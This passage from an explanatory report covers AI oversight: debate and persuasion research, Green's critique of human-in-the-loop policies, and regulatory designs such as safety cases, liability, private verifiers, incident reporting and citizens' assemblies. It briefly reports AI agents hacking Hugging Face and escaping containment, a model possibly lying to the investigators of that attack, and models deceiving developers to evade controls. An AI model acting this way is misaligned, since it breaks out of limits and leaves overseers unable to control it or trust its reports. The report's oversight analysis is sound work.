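Engels and colleagues still estimated a low success rate for debate, 51.7% at a gap of 400 points in general ability, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven. That estimate assumes the best possible chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. A judge who picked sides at random would succeed 50% of the time, so debate would provide almost no oversight at this gap. The models are now old and the debates were simple, so the exact figure matters less than the warning that a method which works across a small gap may fail across a large one.

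### Persuasion and judgment

The finding that stronger models were no better at misleading AI judges may not apply to people. In four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

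The study doesn't show how often AI could mislead a careful overseer, because persuading someone to donate is different from convincing an engineer that a faulty bridge design is safe. But it does mean that an overseer's feeling of being convinced is weak evidence that the AI is right. A debate may offset the problem by giving the AI an equally persuasive opponent. An overseer can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on eloquence, such as a quotation they can look up or an input that makes a program fail.

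For some judgments, there is nothing like this to look up or run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models have not clearly improved on this. In a rerun Sarah Wang published in November, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

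Experts also seem to disagree often about such proposals, given the human figure of 77%, so there may be no clear standard to train a model on. If a critic has to be better than the judge to be useful, as Elasky and colleagues found, today's models would do little to help an experienced researcher choose between two proposals, though they could still check the calculations in each one.

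## How can institutions oversee AI without expecting fluency from everyone?

When nobody can reliably check a system's answers, an institution can still decide whether to use the system at all. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this decision should be the main safeguard when governments use algorithms, because people are very bad at the checking most policies require of them.

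### Green's case against relying on a human check

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. These texts generally rely on the assumption that someone who looks at an algorithm's output can tell when it is wrong.

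Green found little support for this. A ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing where a person already signs off every case, and an agency can get around it by adding someone to approve the results. Discretion often makes matters worse. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges who saw risk scores for defendants often overrode recommendations to release them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. None of the policies that call for "meaningful" involvement defines the term.

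Green also thinks a weak check can make a bad system look safe and give its buyers someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the COMPAS case, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges see risk scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can never change a decision.

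Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. In a written report, the agency would have to show that the use crosses no "red line", and explain how much the decision depends on individual judgment and why the algorithm deserves trust. If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would also need experiments showing that they can, ideally first with laypeople and then with the officials who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the report. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

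Later evidence mostly supports Green's scepticism. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. The Swedish screening trial tested radiologists and AI together, which is close to the kind of evidence Green asks for, and its results were good.

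Other researchers have tried to improve human oversight. Gaube and colleagues would assign the role explicitly, train people for it, and judge it by whether harms become rarer or less severe. They also cite Green's point that people may be unable to oversee some systems at all. Johann Laux argued in 2023 that institutions should be designed to distrust the overseers too, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve.

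Green's proposal has practical weaknesses. It requires an agency to prove its case before adopting an algorithm, but lets the agency keep its current procedure without proving anything, even if that procedure is worse. The proof also goes out of date. If a city council approves a chatbot for benefit claims in March and the supplier replaces the underlying model in June, the council has to start again or trust the supplier's word that nothing important has changed. The council also needs someone who can tell a sound report from a poor one.

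Five other designs deal with that last problem in different ways:

| Design | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides | What the decision-maker still has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or safety case | the developer | a regulator | how to find the weak step in an argument |
| Liability and insurance | the victim, the company and its insurer | a court, while the insurer sets the price of cover | what reasonable care is, and how likely a loss is |
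| Private verifiers | a licensed outside firm | the verifier, with the government above it | whether the verifiers are honest and competent |
| Incident reporting | companies, users and victims | a regulator | statistics, and what counts as an incident |
| Citizens' assembly | invited experts | members of the public, usually as advisers | enough to question the experts |

### Making the developer prove safety

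In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide as a sedative. She did not know that it caused severe birth defects, but she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more until news of the defects arrived from Europe. Because the company had to show that its drug was safe, Kelsey could protect the public without discovering the danger herself. But she still needed her training as a doctor and pharmacologist to see that the studies were weak.

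Drug companies run the trials, and the FDA's staff examine the data. In difficult cases, a committee of outside specialists lends the agency its expertise by questioning both sides in public and voting, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote. Daval and colleagues reported in 2023 that over 12 years the FDA had approved nearly all the drugs its committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. One drug it approved despite a committee's opposition was Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment, in 2021. Ten of the 11 advisers had voted against treating the company's one favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was unsure. Three advisers then resigned, and the company abandoned the drug in 2024.

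The EU's panel of 60 independent AI experts can issue an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from the model's maker.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers of the most capable models to face a test like the one for new aircraft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which he calls for mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also argues for mandatory vetting,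 comparing AI to cars and medicines. A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would ban the release of covered models whose developers refused to take part in a federal testing programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that releasing a model won't help anyone attack a power grid. The developer might support this by claiming that the model can't plan such an attack, citing test results, and that its filters would stop anyone who tried to use it for one. An official who couldn't build a model could still question a step in the argument, for example by asking whether the testers had the same tools that paying customers will get.

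Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But gaps in a long safety case can be hard to spot. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, even though contractors had produced a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the contractors had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe.

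There is also less agreement about what counts as good evidence in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a blueprint for federal rules and found that its main requirements, including risk evaluations and audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A drug reviewer can reject a trial for falling short of an accepted method, but an AI reviewer would often have to work out what the method should be and then defend that choice against the company that knows the model best.

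### Liability and insurance

If courts hold companies responsible for harm, no official has to approve a model in advance. The victim sues, both sides produce evidence, and a judge or jury decides, often by asking whether the company took reasonable care. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to use what it knows about its own system, and gives its insurer a reason to inspect the system. In the 1860s, American boiler insurers began hiring engineers to do inspections, so a mill owner could run a boiler more safely without being an engineer.

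Victims may struggle to prove a claim against a company that holds all the records. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft House bill meant to make it easier to sue AI developers. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A court can presume that the software was defective if the victim shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps judges who can't follow every technical detail, though they still have to decide whether a defect is likely.

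Insurers usually base prices on records of past losses, and they have few for AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to learn how to inspect it.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its maker could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $100 million, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Compulsory insurance would solve this only if someone were willing to cover the other $900 billion.

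### Private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a way for governments to set goals for AI without working out the technical details. Governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements, but if they leave this to industry, private companies end up making value judgments that elected officials should make. A government would instead set an outcome, such as a limit on how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI approves. It would then license private regulators to achieve that outcome and require each bank to hire one.

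A private regulator could use its own AI to sample a bank's transactions. Under *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, the regulator would have to show that it was achieving outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. Officials would then need to measure fraud, which is much easier than understanding how the regulator's software finds it. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the paper, works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme might regulate.

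American legislators have adopted a version of this idea and call the private bodies "independent verification organizations". The most ambitious bill is Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest AI developers would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. If the company challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it, whereas a drug company has to justify a new drug before anyone can buy it.

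The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that methods can change as models do. But the bill gives verifiers more than technical work, because they would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. That involves deciding how much risk of mass death to accept in return for better software, which is the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark wanted to keep in public hands.

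The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill, before it became law, that gave civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified. A later version instead created a seven-member commission to set standards. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" needed for so many industries.

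The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the immunity and the commission. It requires a state agency to develop criteria for approving verifiers by January 2028, with help from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors.

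Other states have moved at different speeds. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists Illinois's audit law as enacted by August. Virginia has ordered a study of verifiers and Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot scheme, according to press releases from Fathom (2026), which campaigns for verifiers and sponsored the California bill.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
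| FRONTIER Act (federal) | make the largest developers retain a licensed verifier | introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | set up approval of verifiers, with voluntary use | signed 9 September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | require yearly outside audits of large developers' compliance | enacted by August 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | run a voluntary pilot | passed by the legislature in 2026 |
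| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | study the idea | signed April 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Even bills that clear committee can stall. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. If passed, it will stop states from imposing their own new audit and verification duties for catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

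Outsiders may find it hard to judge the quality of a verifier's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. A minister or an insurer could use the level to judge how much a certificate is worth without reading the audit. According to the paper, even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

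### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei suggests as a model for AI regulation, has for decades delegated much of its checking to selected employees of aircraft makers. These employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, because the makers know their aircraft best and the FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to check everything itself. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff were overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme.

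Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The company first described a version that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let a single sensor's reading activate the software, but key FAA officials did not learn how much the software had changed. The software played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee investigated, and its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA had perceived undue pressure.

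A shortage of expertise explains only part of the failure, because the FAA's engineers could have understood a stronger nose-down command if they had known about it. The agency depended on Boeing to report what had changed, and Boeing paid the people who did the checking. Delegation has not always gone badly, since US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while the FAA was delegating a great deal. But delegation is risky when the regulator can't tell which parts of the work it should take back.

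An AI verifier would be a separate company, which should help, but it would still depend on its client for money and sometimes for computing power and AI models. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR investigated using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The Next Web reports that the investigators had an OpenAI model read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, which people would otherwise have had to read themselves. They couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack.

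California will let verifiers charge market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result. Verifiers will still want repeat business. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that AI companies' safety claims rest entirely on their own tests or on assessors they chose. Anthropic's proposals include government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

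An experiment on industrial pollution suggests that this would work. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial in which auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, while independent engineers remeasured some of the emissions. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The state could recheck an auditor because it knew how to measure smoke. Rechecking an AI verifier is harder, but a government could at least repeat some of its tests.

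### Judging AI by its results

A regulator can also look at what happens when people use a system, without examining how it works. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty, covering incidents such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

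Reports like these are useful to people with little technical knowledge. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A legislator can see that OpenAI failed to contain the agents without understanding how they broke in.

But someone has to notice the incident first. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale in the United States for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Bias in an AI system's lending decisions would be just as hard to spot from individual complaints, so a regulator needs data on all the decisions and someone who can analyse it.

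A clean record can also be misleading. If a system handles n cases without a serious incident, the 95% upper limit on its incident rate is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 incidents in a million uses. Waiting for results offers no protection against a disaster that could happen only once.

Companies and their staff may also keep quiet if a report can lead to a fine. American aviation deals with this by sending confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which can't punish pilots. A similar body could collect confidential reports of near misses from AI engineers, while the regulator kept its power to punish companies that concealed actual harm.

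### Citizens' assemblies

Some decisions about AI need public judgment more than technical skill. A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to reflect the population. They hear from and question experts, discuss the issue among themselves and make recommendations. An assembly could carry out the democratic review Green proposes, though its members would be even less likely than city councillors to know anything about algorithms at the start.

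People do learn at such events. In 1994 researchers brought about 300 randomly selected British people together for a weekend to discuss crime. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from about 50% to about 80%. But remembering a fact is much easier than finding a flaw in a model evaluation, and nobody seems to have tested whether an assembly can find such flaws.

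Two British citizens' juries, with 18 members each, show what laypeople can add to AI oversight. They spent five days considering whether an AI system should be more accurate or easier to explain. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, they preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. A machine-learning expert has no special authority on that choice, and a regulator writing separate rules for hospitals and employers could use the juries' answers.

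Organisers can steer an assembly by choosing the experts and the question. If every speaker comes from an AI company, the members may never hear about a risk the companies would rather not discuss. Letting members call their own witnesses reduces this problem, but only if they know enough to realise who is missing. Governments can also ignore the result. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

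### Does the need for expertise just move elsewhere?

One objection to all five designs is that somebody still has to understand AI. A licence needs a reviewer who can find the weak step, a lawsuit needs expert witnesses, a verifier needs testers, incident data need an analyst, and an assembly needs people worth listening to. Court-appointed experts and the staff of parliamentary technology offices also have to understand AI.

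Centralizing expertise does not remove the need for it, but it can greatly reduce the number of experts required. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each had to evaluate a diagnostic tool independently, the country would need at least 6,000 people able to do so. A central team of 40 could test the tool once for all of them, leaving each hospital to check whether it works on its own patients. A mistake by the central team would reach every hospital, so a second team should repeat some of its tests.

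The remaining decision-makers may also need more ordinary knowledge. An official who can't build a model can still assign auditors at random, ask who paid for a test, or compare error rates before and after an update. These skills go out of date much more slowly than knowledge of a particular system.

The objection is harder to answer for the most advanced models, because moving the work to specialists helps only if they have reliable methods, and for catastrophic risks they often don't. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessing AI as an open technical and policy challenge, with little agreement even on which risks matter most. A licensed verifier with a poor test could make matters worse by certifying a dangerous model, much as Green's token reviewer makes a bad algorithm look safe.

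Someone outside the group of experts also needs to be able to find out when the experts are wrong. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. That would be useful, but an independent verifier can still be incompetent. A small public team could repeat a random sample of the verifiers' tests and publish how often the results differed, which would give legislators a figure they could use without being fluent in AI. Because regulators are already short of testers, it would make sense to hire that team before making private verification compulsory.
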